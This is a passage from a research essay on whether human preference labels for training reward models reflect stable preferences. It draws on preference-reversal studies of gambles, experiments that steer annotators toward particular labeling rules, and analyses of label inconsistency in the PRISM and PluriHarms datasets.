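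This gives the latent-preference view only limited support, because the stable values belong to attributes, while a reward model has to learn a single ranking of whole responses, and here the annotator has two such rankings. For gambles, one can argue that it is right to multiply the prize by the chance of winning it, since a large prize is worth little if there is almost no chance of winning, and that the ratings are therefore the faulty measure. But nobody has a comparable theory of how accuracy and readability should combine.

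The rule people use to combine attributes can also change while the format stays the same. Under a strict adding rule, a zero chance of winning $50 is more attractive than a zero chance of winning $5. Mellers and colleagues found that most participants' ratings switched to the multiplying pattern when prizes of zero or close to it were included. The other items in a batch can therefore affect which rule people use, and a developer who corrects only for the format will miss this.

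Students in Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum's experiment also rated the same gambles about 10 points higher when most of the others were poor than when most were good. The order of the gambles hardly changed, so this effect of the batch is easier to reconcile with a stable preference. An annotator with a queue full of bad responses might similarly rate everything higher while still ranking the responses in the same order.

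### A consistent order with inconsistent gaps

In the graded comparisons that Mellers and colleagues collected, people had something close to a consistent order of preference, at least within that one format. Across 400 sets of three gambles, the typical student's answers formed a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, in only 3%. Such circles should appear often if people built a new preference for every pair from whatever caught their eye.

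The sizes of their preferences were much less consistent. One set contained a 52% chance of $3, a 5% chance of $31.50 and a 9% chance of $17.50. On a scale that ran up to 80, students preferred the first gamble to the second by 10 points and the second to the third by 22. Strong transitivity requires that they prefer the first to the third by at least the larger of those gaps, 22 points, but they preferred it by only 12. The typical student violated strong transitivity in 48% of the sets.

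The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that gaps between scores add up. If 70% of annotators pick A over B and 80% pick B over C, the formula predicts that 90% will pick A over C. A weaker requirement is that the share picking A over C be at least as large as each of the other two shares. When the researchers kept only the direction of each preference and counted how many students chose each gamble, 44% of the sets violated even this requirement.

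Mellers and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to an attribute when the options barely differ on it. If two gambles offer a 5% and a 9% chance of winning, the chances look about the same, so people choose mainly by the prizes and show a stronger preference than they otherwise would. If the same happens with AI responses, annotators comparing two equally accurate answers could strongly favor one for its tone, and the reward model would learn to give tone too much weight relative to accuracy. The formula would then misestimate how much annotators care about each attribute, even if their preference order were stable.

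### Learning what one prefers

Another explanation for reversals is that the people who make them are beginners. The economist Charles Plott, whose experiments with David Grether had failed to eliminate reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under this hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their answers reflect them. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he keeps it because no alternative "accomplishes so much".

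The market experiments in which two teams eliminated reversals fit this hypothesis well, but they are also compatible with traders only learning to avoid penalties. A trader who prices a bet too high relative to his own choices loses money to anyone who notices, so he learns that something is wrong and has a reason to fix it. He can fix it by lowering the price or by changing his choice. If he is discovering a preference he already had, different markets should lead him to the same ranking of the bets, but if he is only learning to avoid penalties, he may settle on whichever ranking the market makes easiest to adopt.

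Incentives alone don't seem to be enough. Mellers and colleagues repeated their experiment with 24 new students, who played one gamble from each of the four tasks for real money. For each rating or pricing task, the experimenters drew two gambles at random and the student played the one he or she had ranked higher. For the comparison task, the student played the preferred gamble from a randomly drawn pair. Ranking the gambles by true preference in every format was therefore in the students' interest. The table gives the typical student's rate of reversals in the usual direction, for pairs of gambles with about the same average payout:

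| Formats compared | Nothing at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price and rating | 51% | 45% |
| Selling price and comparison | 36% | 22% |
| Buying price and rating | 35% | 29% |
| Buying price and comparison | 24% | 18% |
| Comparison and rating | 18% | 27% |

Reversals between prices and the other formats became somewhat less common. Reversals between comparisons and ratings, the formats reward model developers use, became more common, though with so few students the increase could be due to chance. In both experiments, only 4% of answers reversed in the opposite direction. The students saw gambles one at a time when rating them and side by side when comparing them, which may explain some of the difference. They also received no feedback until the end, so this was a test of incentives, not of Plott's whole hypothesis.

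Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) looked at practice more directly in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They take a position between the two camps, arguing that people construct preferences in an unfamiliar area and develop stable ones as they gain experience. For example, an expectant father doesn't know whether he wants a heavy stroller or a light one, but he may be sure after pushing a heavy one for a year.

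To study how preferences stabilize from the beginning, the experiments used unpleasant noises, because nobody had experience with choosing among them. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted toward the participant's pay. In the first study, 84 students spent 20 trials getting to know the noises. One group only read descriptions, while another read them and heard the noises. Two further groups chose between noises and then heard the one they had picked. One of these groups had an easy choice, because the two noises were equally loud and long but one was worth fewer points. The other group had to weigh points against loudness and length. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pair. Preferences stabilized fastest among those who had faced tradeoffs. Two later studies found that making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also increased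 stability.

This is only partly encouraging for annotators. They get plenty of practice at choosing, but many pairs are like the easy noises, with one response better in every way. They also rarely experience the outcome. An annotator who compares two answers about sleep doesn't then follow the advice for a month. Even when practice makes preferences stable, it may have helped create them, as Hoeffler and Ariely's title suggests. A developer who trains annotators on one set of examples could get very consistent labels that a different set would have changed.

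### Close calls

People may also reverse their choices because they are unsure which option they like better. In this account, a preference is more like a range than a point, and a person's answer depends on where in that range they are when asked.

Tversky's pair of bets, the likely $4 and the unlikely $40, shows how this could produce reversals mostly in one direction. Suppose someone would consider any price from $3.00 to $3.80 reasonable for the safer bet and any price from $2 to $8 reasonable for the riskier one. The range is wider for the riskier bet because its price could be anything up to $40, while no one should pay more than $4 for the safer bet. If the person picks a price at random from each range, the riskier bet gets the higher price 77% of the time. If the choice between the bets is a toss-up, the person will choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher in 38% of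 cases, and do the opposite in only 12%.

The same reasoning implies that reversals can also go in the other direction. If people have to value a bet by naming an equally attractive chance of winning some large prize, instead of a price, the safer bet may be harder to value. In *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Butler and Loomes (2007) measured how unsure people were and found that a model of imprecision predicts two opposite forms of reversal, one of which had apparently not been reported before. This gives the model an advantage over explanations designed only to fit the familiar direction.

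More data would not solve the problem. The person in the example gives the riskier bet an average price of $5.00 and the safer one $3.40, and asking a thousand times would only make those averages more precise. The format turns the person's uncertainty into a bias, so the bias counts as a procedural artifact rather than random error.

If reversals happen because the two options are close in value, they should become rarer as one option gets clearly better. In Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum's data, average ratings and average prices disagreed in the usual direction for 41% of pairs with matched average payouts in one batch and 55% in the other. For pairs with unequal average payouts, the figures were 13% and 14%.

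The rating and pricing groups disagreed even about some pairs of gambles with very different average payoffs. In the rating groups, 54% of students considered a 94% chance of $3 more attractive than a 17% chance of $56.70, which pays more than three times as much on average. In the pricing groups, 89% put the higher price on the $56.70 gamble. Uncertainty about two nearly equal options can't easily explain this disagreement, but the adding and multiplying rules can.

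### Changing the labels while the reward stays fixed

In all of these experiments, researchers had to infer people's preferences from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this by teaching participants what to value. The participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle delivers goods on a grid. Each move costs money for fuel, collecting coins and reaching the destination earn money, and hitting a sheep loses money. The participants then watched pairs of short paths and picked the better one in each.

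Even with the payoffs settled, there are different ways to decide which path is better. This kind of training usually assumes the partial return model, in which people prefer the path that has earned more so far. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of each choice, using the total earned on each path as its score.

The regret model assumes that people prefer the path with better decisions. Regret is the amount a path gives up compared with the best possible play. When every move has a certain effect,

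regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the total earned on the path and V is the most the vehicle could still earn from a given position. The regret model uses the same formula for the probability, with path 2's regret minus path 1's regret in place of the difference in earnings.

Suppose a vehicle starts five moves from its destination. It loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 point for each coin, which it can collect only once, and gains 50 points for reaching the destination. On path 1, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects three coins, so it has 0 points and ends eight moves away. On path 2, it makes three moves toward the destination, so it has −3 points and ends two moves away.

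- Path 1 can still earn 42, for a final total of 42.
- Path 2 can still earn 48, for a final total of 45, which is the best possible.

The partial return model predicts that people will pick path 1 with a probability of 0.95, while the regret model predicts path 2 with the same probability. Two people with the same values could therefore give different labels, depending on how they understood the question.

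The researchers tried three ways to move people toward one model or the other. In one experiment, they showed people each path's earnings or its regret but didn't tell them to use the figure. In another, they taught people to calculate the figure and had them practice labeling with it. In the last, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

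| Change to the procedure | People per group | Labels matching partial return | Labels matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Train people to use it | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Train, then label a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Change the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In each cell, the first number is for people the researchers did not steer, and the second is for people steered toward that model. Showing people the value that the model calculates and training them to use it had large effects, especially for partial return. Training toward regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation tired people out. Changing a few words in the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one reworded question moved people toward regret,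 although the researchers had meant it to move them toward a third model.

These results call for some caution because the groups were small and the researchers excluded many people. They dropped 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the training experiment, they dropped only one of the 11 people taught regret but nine of 19 in each of the other groups, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training. Still, better understanding of the payoffs can't explain the main pattern, because it should have made labels fit both models better, but each group's labels fitted its own model best.

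One reading of these results is that developers can repair the labeling interface. When the screen showed the relevant figure and the researchers used the matching formula, they could usually learn a better reward function from the steered labels than from the unsteered ones, in that a vehicle trained on it played almost perfectly more often. Labels made under two different rules thus helped them get closer to the same payoffs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds because they contain different information. A system can learn from partial return labels that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from regret labels that buying the ticket was a bad idea. On this reading, formats don't have to produce the same answers, as long as the developer knows how preferences lead to answers in each one.

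The other reading is that the interface determines what gets recorded. The researchers asked trained participants how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had learned regret gave an average of 6.3, and those who had learned partial return gave 4.2. About three-quarters of the second group's labels followed the rule even though the group only half accepted it, and a developer could not have seen those doubts in the dataset. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves argue that labels for language models are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.

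The repair reading fits the game well because the researchers had supplied the payoffs and could check what they recovered. They did not have to show that people already had a reward function, which is disputed when annotators judge an essay or emotional support. The two models are also mostly equivalent when annotators judge a single response, so the difference between them matters more for AI agents that take many steps. An annotator watching a coding agent might reward it for the tests that pass now or for a decision that will make the program easier to finish.

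### What stable preferences would predict

If annotators have stable preferences, the formats should disagree less about pairs with a wide gap in quality. To test this fairly, a researcher needs to measure the gap separately, for example by asking other annotators in several formats. Otherwise, the researcher could easily call a pair close just because the formats disagreed about it. The gambles mostly fit this prediction, with some large exceptions.

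Practice should also reduce disagreement and lead people to the same order whichever format they practiced in. If annotators trained on comparisons settled on a different order from similar annotators trained on ratings, practice would be shaping their preferences instead of helping them report preferences they already had.

Finally, disagreement between formats should mostly disappear once a developer models how each format affects answers. A model with one score per response and a separate answering rule for each format should predict new labels about as well as a model with separate scores for each format. The small increase in misfit for gambles, from 7% to 9%, is promising, although it measures how well the models fit existing answers, not how well they predict new ones. The developer would have to restrict the answering rules in advance, because a flexible enough rule could reconcile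 almost any two sets of labels. Even then, the data might not be enough to identify the underlying score. But if practiced annotators kept reversing on pairs with a wide gap, and no reasonable answering rule could explain it, it would be hard to maintain that they were all reporting one stable order.

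## The view that labels are judgments made for a purpose

People who hold the judgment view evaluate a preference label by asking what it is for and whether the annotator and the procedure served that purpose. They don't need to settle whether the annotator had a preference before answering. An umpire's calls can be judged in much the same way. His call makes a pitch officially a strike, but the rulebook defines the strike zone, so he can make a bad call even if no official strike existed before it.

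Suppose a developer wants a chat assistant to avoid harm. A user writes, "I took a sleeping pill an hour ago and I'm still awake. Can I take another?" Response A gives the dose limits printed on the packets of common brands and lists the signs of an overdose. Response B declines to discuss doses and tells the user to call a pharmacist. The developer shows 100 annotators both responses and asks which is more harmful, and 60 say A. When the same people later see each response on its own and rate its harm from 1 to 7, 60 give B the higher rating. Perhaps annotators think a refusal is safe when they compare it with a list of doses, but think it leaves the user without help when they see it alone. Whether anything went wrong depends on what the developer wanted from the annotators.

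### Standards for constructing a preference

Some decision analysts, who help people make complicated choices, accept that people construct their preferences partly in answering questions, and conclude that this construction should follow standards. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1993) proposed standards for contingent valuation, a type of survey in which people put a dollar value on something without a market price, such as a clean lake. In 1989, a US appeals court had given such surveys the same standing as evidence from people's actual behavior in calculating what polluters owe.

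Gregory and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much a dollar value can depend on the question. People judged how serious a death from alcohol, cancer or some other cause was for society by saying how many times greater or smaller it was than a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, yet the groups gave nearly the same multipliers, so their dollar figures differed about a hundredfold. A death from alcohol came out at 0.91 times the larger sum and 0.89 times the smaller one, or about $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94. Gregory and colleagues allow for other explanations, but they read the result as a sign that people can have strong values without having any sum of money in mind.

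If the dollar value doesn't exist before the survey, nobody can check the survey against it. Gregory and colleagues therefore judge a method by how it works, and they propose five standards:

- Cover every dimension of value. People who have to give one overall figure for something complicated tend to simplify, and they leave out things that matter to them.
- Keep refusals low. In one survey about air quality, 35% of respondents refused to name a sum or said zero, even though their other answers showed that they valued cleaner air strongly.
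- Exclude irrelevant considerations. People may ask for more money if a chemical company they detest caused the damage, but blame has no bearing on the size of the loss under the law.
- Separate facts from values. Most people can't become experts on the ecology of a lake, and they don't need to be experts to say what they care about.
- Ask the right question. A polluter has to pay for the damage, so it makes little sense to ask residents what they would pay out of their own pockets.

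The sleeping pill question does badly on several of these. Annotators have to estimate the risk of an overdose, decide how much it matters that a sleepless user gets no help, and combine the two judgments in one click. Some will probably also mark down the colder response for its tone, which has little to do with harm.

Gregory and colleagues' remedy is to break the judgment into parts. Small groups of affected people, such as conservationists and local business owners, first list everything that matters to them about the lake. They then score the possible outcomes on each item from 0 to 100 and say how much each item matters relative to the others. The analyst combines the scores, converts the total to dollars, and varies the scores and weights to see which ones change the result. The process includes consistency checks. For example, someone who says that scenic beauty matters twice as much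 as fishing, and fishing four times as much as tourism, should agree that scenic beauty matters eight times as much as tourism. The process involves fewer than 100 people, compared with hundreds or thousands in an ordinary survey, because the analyst spends much longer with each group.

When they proposed this method, they knew of nobody who had used it to put a price on environmental damage, and they weren't sure what it would cost. They also conceded that it would affect people's values, as every method does. Its advantage is that the analyst records each step, so critics can see what people took into account.

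*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) calls for a "building code", a set of guidelines to reduce faults in how people construct preferences, and says the code must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. Gregory and colleagues' standard about irrelevant considerations shows why. Blame should not affect an estimate of damages, but a survey meant to predict a public vote should let blame count, because it will affect how people vote. Similarly, a developer who wants to predict which response users will like should let tone count, while one who wants to know which response is safer should exclude it.

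*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* offers a little evidence that such a code can work. Anderson and Clemen tested a training process with two managers of oyster habitats. The managers first worked through unrelated problems using values the analysts supplied, then practiced on a familiar decision, and then turned to the oysters. Their final weights appeared free of the prominence effect, but two managers are too few to show that the process would work for a large team of annotators.

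### What counts as an artifact

If labels are judgments made for a purpose, a developer still has to decide whose judgment they should express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators might have. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority of their own as representatives of the public. The meaning of "artifact" depends on which role they have.

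Annotators who extend the designers' judgment should answer as they think the designers would. Coyne's clearest example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and screened annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. In this case, an artifact is any effect of the procedure that moves labels away from what the designers intend. Suppose the designers of the sleep assistant want it to give printed dose limits. The comparison screen then produced an artifact if it made A look more harmful. An effect that moved labels toward the designers' policy would do no damage. But an annotator who sincerely considered A more harmful in every format would still give the wrong label.

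Developers often check for such departures with gold labels, which are answers the designers wrote themselves. If the designers used the same comparison screen as the labelers, the screen may have influenced both groups in the same way, and high agreement between them would hide the artifact.

The developer might instead want evidence about a fact, such as which response would lead to more injuries. In that case, an artifact is a measurement error. The majorities in the two formats gave opposite answers, so at least one was wrong, as with the students who predicted companies' market values. Researchers could in principle check the answers by studying what users do after reading each response. The annotators' preferences don't matter for this purpose, even if they are stable.

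Labels can also be evidence about public opinion, as when the developer asks, "Would most people consider this harmful?" The developer is then estimating the share of the public who consider A more harmful, and an artifact is anything that makes the estimate too high or too low. This definition is difficult to apply to the reversal. If the public would also call A more harmful by 60% to 40% in a comparison but B more harmful by 60% to 40% in separate ratings, there is no single share to estimate until someone decides which question counts.

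When annotators exercise authority, their labels count because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has to agree to be bound by what they decide. An artifact in this case is like a flaw in a voting rule. If undecided annotators tend to pick the response on the left, always putting response A there is unfair in the way a fixed order of names on a ballot can be. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers would be another flaw.

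A result that changes with the procedure isn't enough to show a flaw, because fair voting rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. Suppose the developer adds response C, which gives the dose limits and also urges the user to call a pharmacist. From least to most harmful, 40 annotators rank the responses A, C, B, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 rank them C, A, B. If each annotator votes for the least harmful response, A wins with 40 votes. If they vote on one pair at a time, C wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35, though no one has changed their mind or misread the question.

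Coyne argues that the annotators' job should also determine whom a developer hires and how the developer checks and combines the labels:

| Annotators' job | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Gold labels, or agreement among annotators | A yes-or-no result is usually enough |
| Supply evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Agreement among annotators | A yes-or-no result is usually enough |
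| Supply evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know what the public thinks | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share of votes |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The wording of the question can push annotators toward one of these jobs. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" are being asked for the designers' view, while those given a question that begins "As a representative of the community" are being asked to use their own authority. On the judgment view, these are different questions, so different answers don't violate procedure invariance. The plain question "Which is more harmful?" fits any of the jobs, and each annotator may pick a different one. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects that it helps explain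 why annotators so often disagree. It might also explain some reversals, since comparing two responses could make annotators think of company policy, while judging one response on its own could make them think of the person who can't sleep. Researchers could test this by stating the job in both formats and seeing whether the reversal shrinks.

Coyne recommends splitting the labeling task and giving each part to suitable people. Pharmacists could judge whether the dose limits in response A are correct. The designers or a representative panel could decide the separate question of whether an assistant should discuss doses at all. Coyne would leave tone mostly to the designers, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds, and would give politically controversial questions to a representative panel. This division follows the same principle as Gregory and colleagues'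 separation of facts from values. The developer still has to combine the separate answers into one reward, and Coyne points out that the same three models apply to that decision.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a general-purpose assistant should not be trained to match preferences at all. A preference ranks two options without giving the reasons. One annotator may label response A more harmful because it gives the wrong dose limit for one brand, while another may give the same label because they think chatbots should never discuss doses. If the developer corrects the limit, only the first annotator has a reason to change the label. A reward model might learn the difference from other examples, but only if the dataset includes responses for which the two reasons lead to different labels.

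Zhi-Xuan and colleagues account for reasons by describing a decision as three steps. A person evaluates each option by several standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, weighs the results against one another, and then decides. The weighing depends on the context, much as the weights in contingent weighting depend on the response format. Sometimes it doesn't rank the options. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they would be at severe risk of poverty and a prosperous country without political freedom. The person may prefer neither country without considering them equal. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in the prosperous country should make the person prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't.

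An annotator torn between A's information and B's caution may be in the same position. Without a tie button, the annotator has to pick one, and small features of the format could easily decide which. A tie button only partly helps, because it records the two responses as equally good. The Bradley–Terry formula likewise gives two responses equal scores when the labels split evenly. Other models can leave such pairs unranked, for instance by giving each response a range of values instead of a single score.

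An annotator may answer readily and still not be expressing a preference. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) studied the dollar amounts that people name in contingent valuation surveys and that jurors set as punitive damages, and concluded that these amounts are better understood as expressions of attitudes than as economic preferences. An annotator who rates the harm of response A at 7 may likewise be expressing disapproval of medical advice from chatbots rather than estimating the danger to this user.

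Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning from preferences can still work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For questions about medicines, the agreed standard might require accurate dose limits and a clear warning, and annotators would check whether each response met it. Some disagreements would then be easier to resolve, because people could look up what the standard requires. But annotators would still have to judge what counts as a clear warning, and the people negotiating the standard would have to answer questions in some format. A standard written in words also doesn't formally define the score each response should get.

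### When two good procedures disagree

Suppose one of the developer's teams collects comparisons and another collects separate ratings. Both follow a good procedure, in which they train their annotators, explain the purpose, and let pharmacists supply the facts. The comparison team concludes that response A is more harmful, and the rating team concludes that B is. If a good procedure is all that makes an answer right, both answers are right and the developer has no reason to choose between them, even though the reward model can't score each response above the other.

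Naming a criterion doesn't remove the contradiction. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* defines a preference as a judgment that one option is superior on some dimension, in this case how ethical it is. Because one treatment cannot be both more and less ethical than another, the article treats reversals between equivalent methods as clear bias, and the same reasoning applies to judgments of harm.

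People who hold the judgment view can accept this argument for some of the purposes Coyne describes. If the label is evidence about injuries, the procedure never defined the answer, so the contradiction usefully shows that one team made a mistake. The same is true if annotators are extending the designers' judgment and the designers have a settled view. The argument is a more serious objection when the label is supposed to express public opinion or the annotators' own authority.

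Even then, the teams can look for the source of their disagreement. If both give the responses the same scores for usefulness and safety but weight the two differently, they can calculate the weight on safety at which the responses would tie, then ask annotators whether safety should count for more than that. Gregory and colleagues suggest something similar when groups arrive at different values for a lake. The analyst goes back to each group and asks whether it would accept small changes that bring the totals closer together. They mention some encouraging evidence that their approach reduces disagreement between polarized groups, but say more research is needed.

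Asking again can also change what people think. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, describe research in which people who were asked once whether they planned to buy a computer were about a third more likely to have bought one months later. If the two teams agree after several rounds of questions, the questioning may have produced the agreement. Gregory and colleagues could accept such agreement as long as the process was careful and open, but it would not show that either team was right at the start.

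One procedure may also suit a given purpose better than another. Separate ratings may be better for predicting how users will react, while a comparison may be more useful for deciding what the assistant ought to do. This is in line with the distinction Payne and colleagues draw between prediction and design.

When annotators exercise authority, the developer can accept the disagreement, just as voters accept an election result even though another fair rule might have produced a different winner. It helps if the developer chooses the procedure before seeing the labels and explains why. If annotators cannot rank two responses, the developer can also leave the pair out of training and let the assistant give either answer.

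These replies don't help a developer who wants to know what the public thinks but gets opposite answers from two equally suitable formats. Choosing a format then amounts to choosing a response. A company may be entitled to make that choice for its own product, but the choice is the designers' judgment. If the company announced that the public considered B safer, this would be what Coyne calls misattribution, which can make responsibility for harm appear to shift from the designers to the annotators.

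## Whether the same person gives the same label twice

An annotator who labels the same pair of responses differently in two formats might also have changed the label if asked the same question twice. Suppose an annotator picks response A over response B 80% of the time in every format. Two labels from this person will differ in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), whether or not the format changes. To measure the effect of the format, researchers therefore need to know how often people change their labels when the format stays the same.

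### Asking again in the same format

The closest thing to a direct test for AI responses is a small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ten people judged answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. Their two judgments matched 68.0% of the time. If everyone was equally inconsistent and every change was a reversal, they picked their usual favorite about 80% of the time, as in the example above. Some changes may have been smaller, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time.

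People who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". Close calls should be less stable, but with so few answers the difference could be due to chance. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, which probably made the labels more reliable but left the model fewer close pairs from which to learn tradeoffs.

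In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger experiment on a different subject. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as the number of dependents and years on the waiting list. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the positions and the order of the features shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, the share of answers that differed from a person's own usual choice averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. The least stable pairs, at 20%, were about as unstable as the comparisons of AI responses.

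People were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features. They changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied, and somewhat more often when they took longer to decide. This fits the idea that a preference is more like a range than a point. Ordinary annotators may change their answers more often than the 404 did, because the 404 were the people, out of 1,410 participants, who kept coming back and passed every attention check.

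*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that a method that makes people's answers change unpredictably is an unreliable way to learn their underlying preferences, even if those preferences never change.

Disagreement between annotators is a poor guide to how consistent each one is. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings were very stable, but agreement between annotators about overall similarity was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators seem to have had consistent but different ideas of what makes two responses similar. Because they rated similarity rather than preference, preference labels may be less stable.

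### Near-duplicates in two public datasets

Annotators for most preference datasets never answer the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental repeats in two datasets where they might find some. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

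Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find near-duplicates that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Near-duplicate pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages are compatible because the pooled rate gives every pair equal weight and the median gives every person equal weight, so the median can be higher. Suppose one annotator is inconsistent on 10 of 100 pairs, a second on one of two pairs, and a third on both of two pairs. The pooled rate is 13 out of 104, or 12.5%. Their individual rates are 10%, 50% and 100%, so the median is 50%.

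In PRISM, though, the two percentages probably describe different sets of pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues used a much larger pool when they tested other similarity cutoffs. At the cutoff that had given them 683 pairs, this pool contained 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, close to the median annotator's 56.4%. They also mention an earlier figure of 26.55% for the share of PRISM annotators with at least one inconsistency. If that figure describes the smaller set, the median annotator in that set had no inconsistencies.

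It matters which pool the median comes from, because PRISM participants rated up to four responses to each opening prompt and two to each later one. Ghafouri and colleagues matched pairs by their prompts. If the larger pool includes different responses to the same prompt, many of its apparent inconsistencies are correct ratings of responses that differ in quality, such as 85 for a good answer and 40 for a bad answer to the same question.

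The smaller set has this problem too. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have given different scores because the texts differed. The rate of inconsistency on true repeats depends on how many of the 547 consistent pairs also had identical responses. If all of them did, the rate was 11% (65 of 612), and if only some did, it was higher.

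In 44 of the 65 pairs, the responses also came from the same language model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 by what seemed to have gone wrong. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" They classed 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

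These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the 44 pairs for being inconsistent. They classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But they identified non-attitudes by the lack of any plausible reason for a preference, so their method partly guaranteed this result.

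Some of the 44 may not involve two separate occasions. After the opening turn, both responses on the screen came from the same model, so a "thank you" could have produced two identical replies at once. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, so perhaps some people scored one copy and left the other near the middle of the slider. Those labels would still be bad, but they would not show a preference changing over time.

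The PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues found were similar requests, not repeats. They judged only three of the seven pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they considered one request more harmful, so a large gap between the ratings could be correct. For instance, a request about how a school records its students' grades had an average rating of 28, while one about what personal details it keeps about them averaged 51. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, the request that Ghafouri and colleagues considered more harmful got the higher rating.

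The three equivalent pairs are more informative:

| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app request, many people gave the two wordings very different scores, but the averages were nearly the same, as random error would produce. The averages for the reactor request differed by 15 points, so the wording had a systematic effect. One version included the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the other gave the aim as maximizing power output, which may sound less worrying to someone who knows little about reactors. But a reworded request is a new item, so a fair test of whether people repeat their labels would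 have to use the same wording both times.

### Whether inconsistent annotators are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the annotators they scored as more inconsistent gave lower harm ratings on average (correlation −0.65). If inconsistent people are systematically more lenient, adding more annotators of the same kind will not cancel out that leniency.

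For this claim, they did not compare near-duplicates. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or fairness, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

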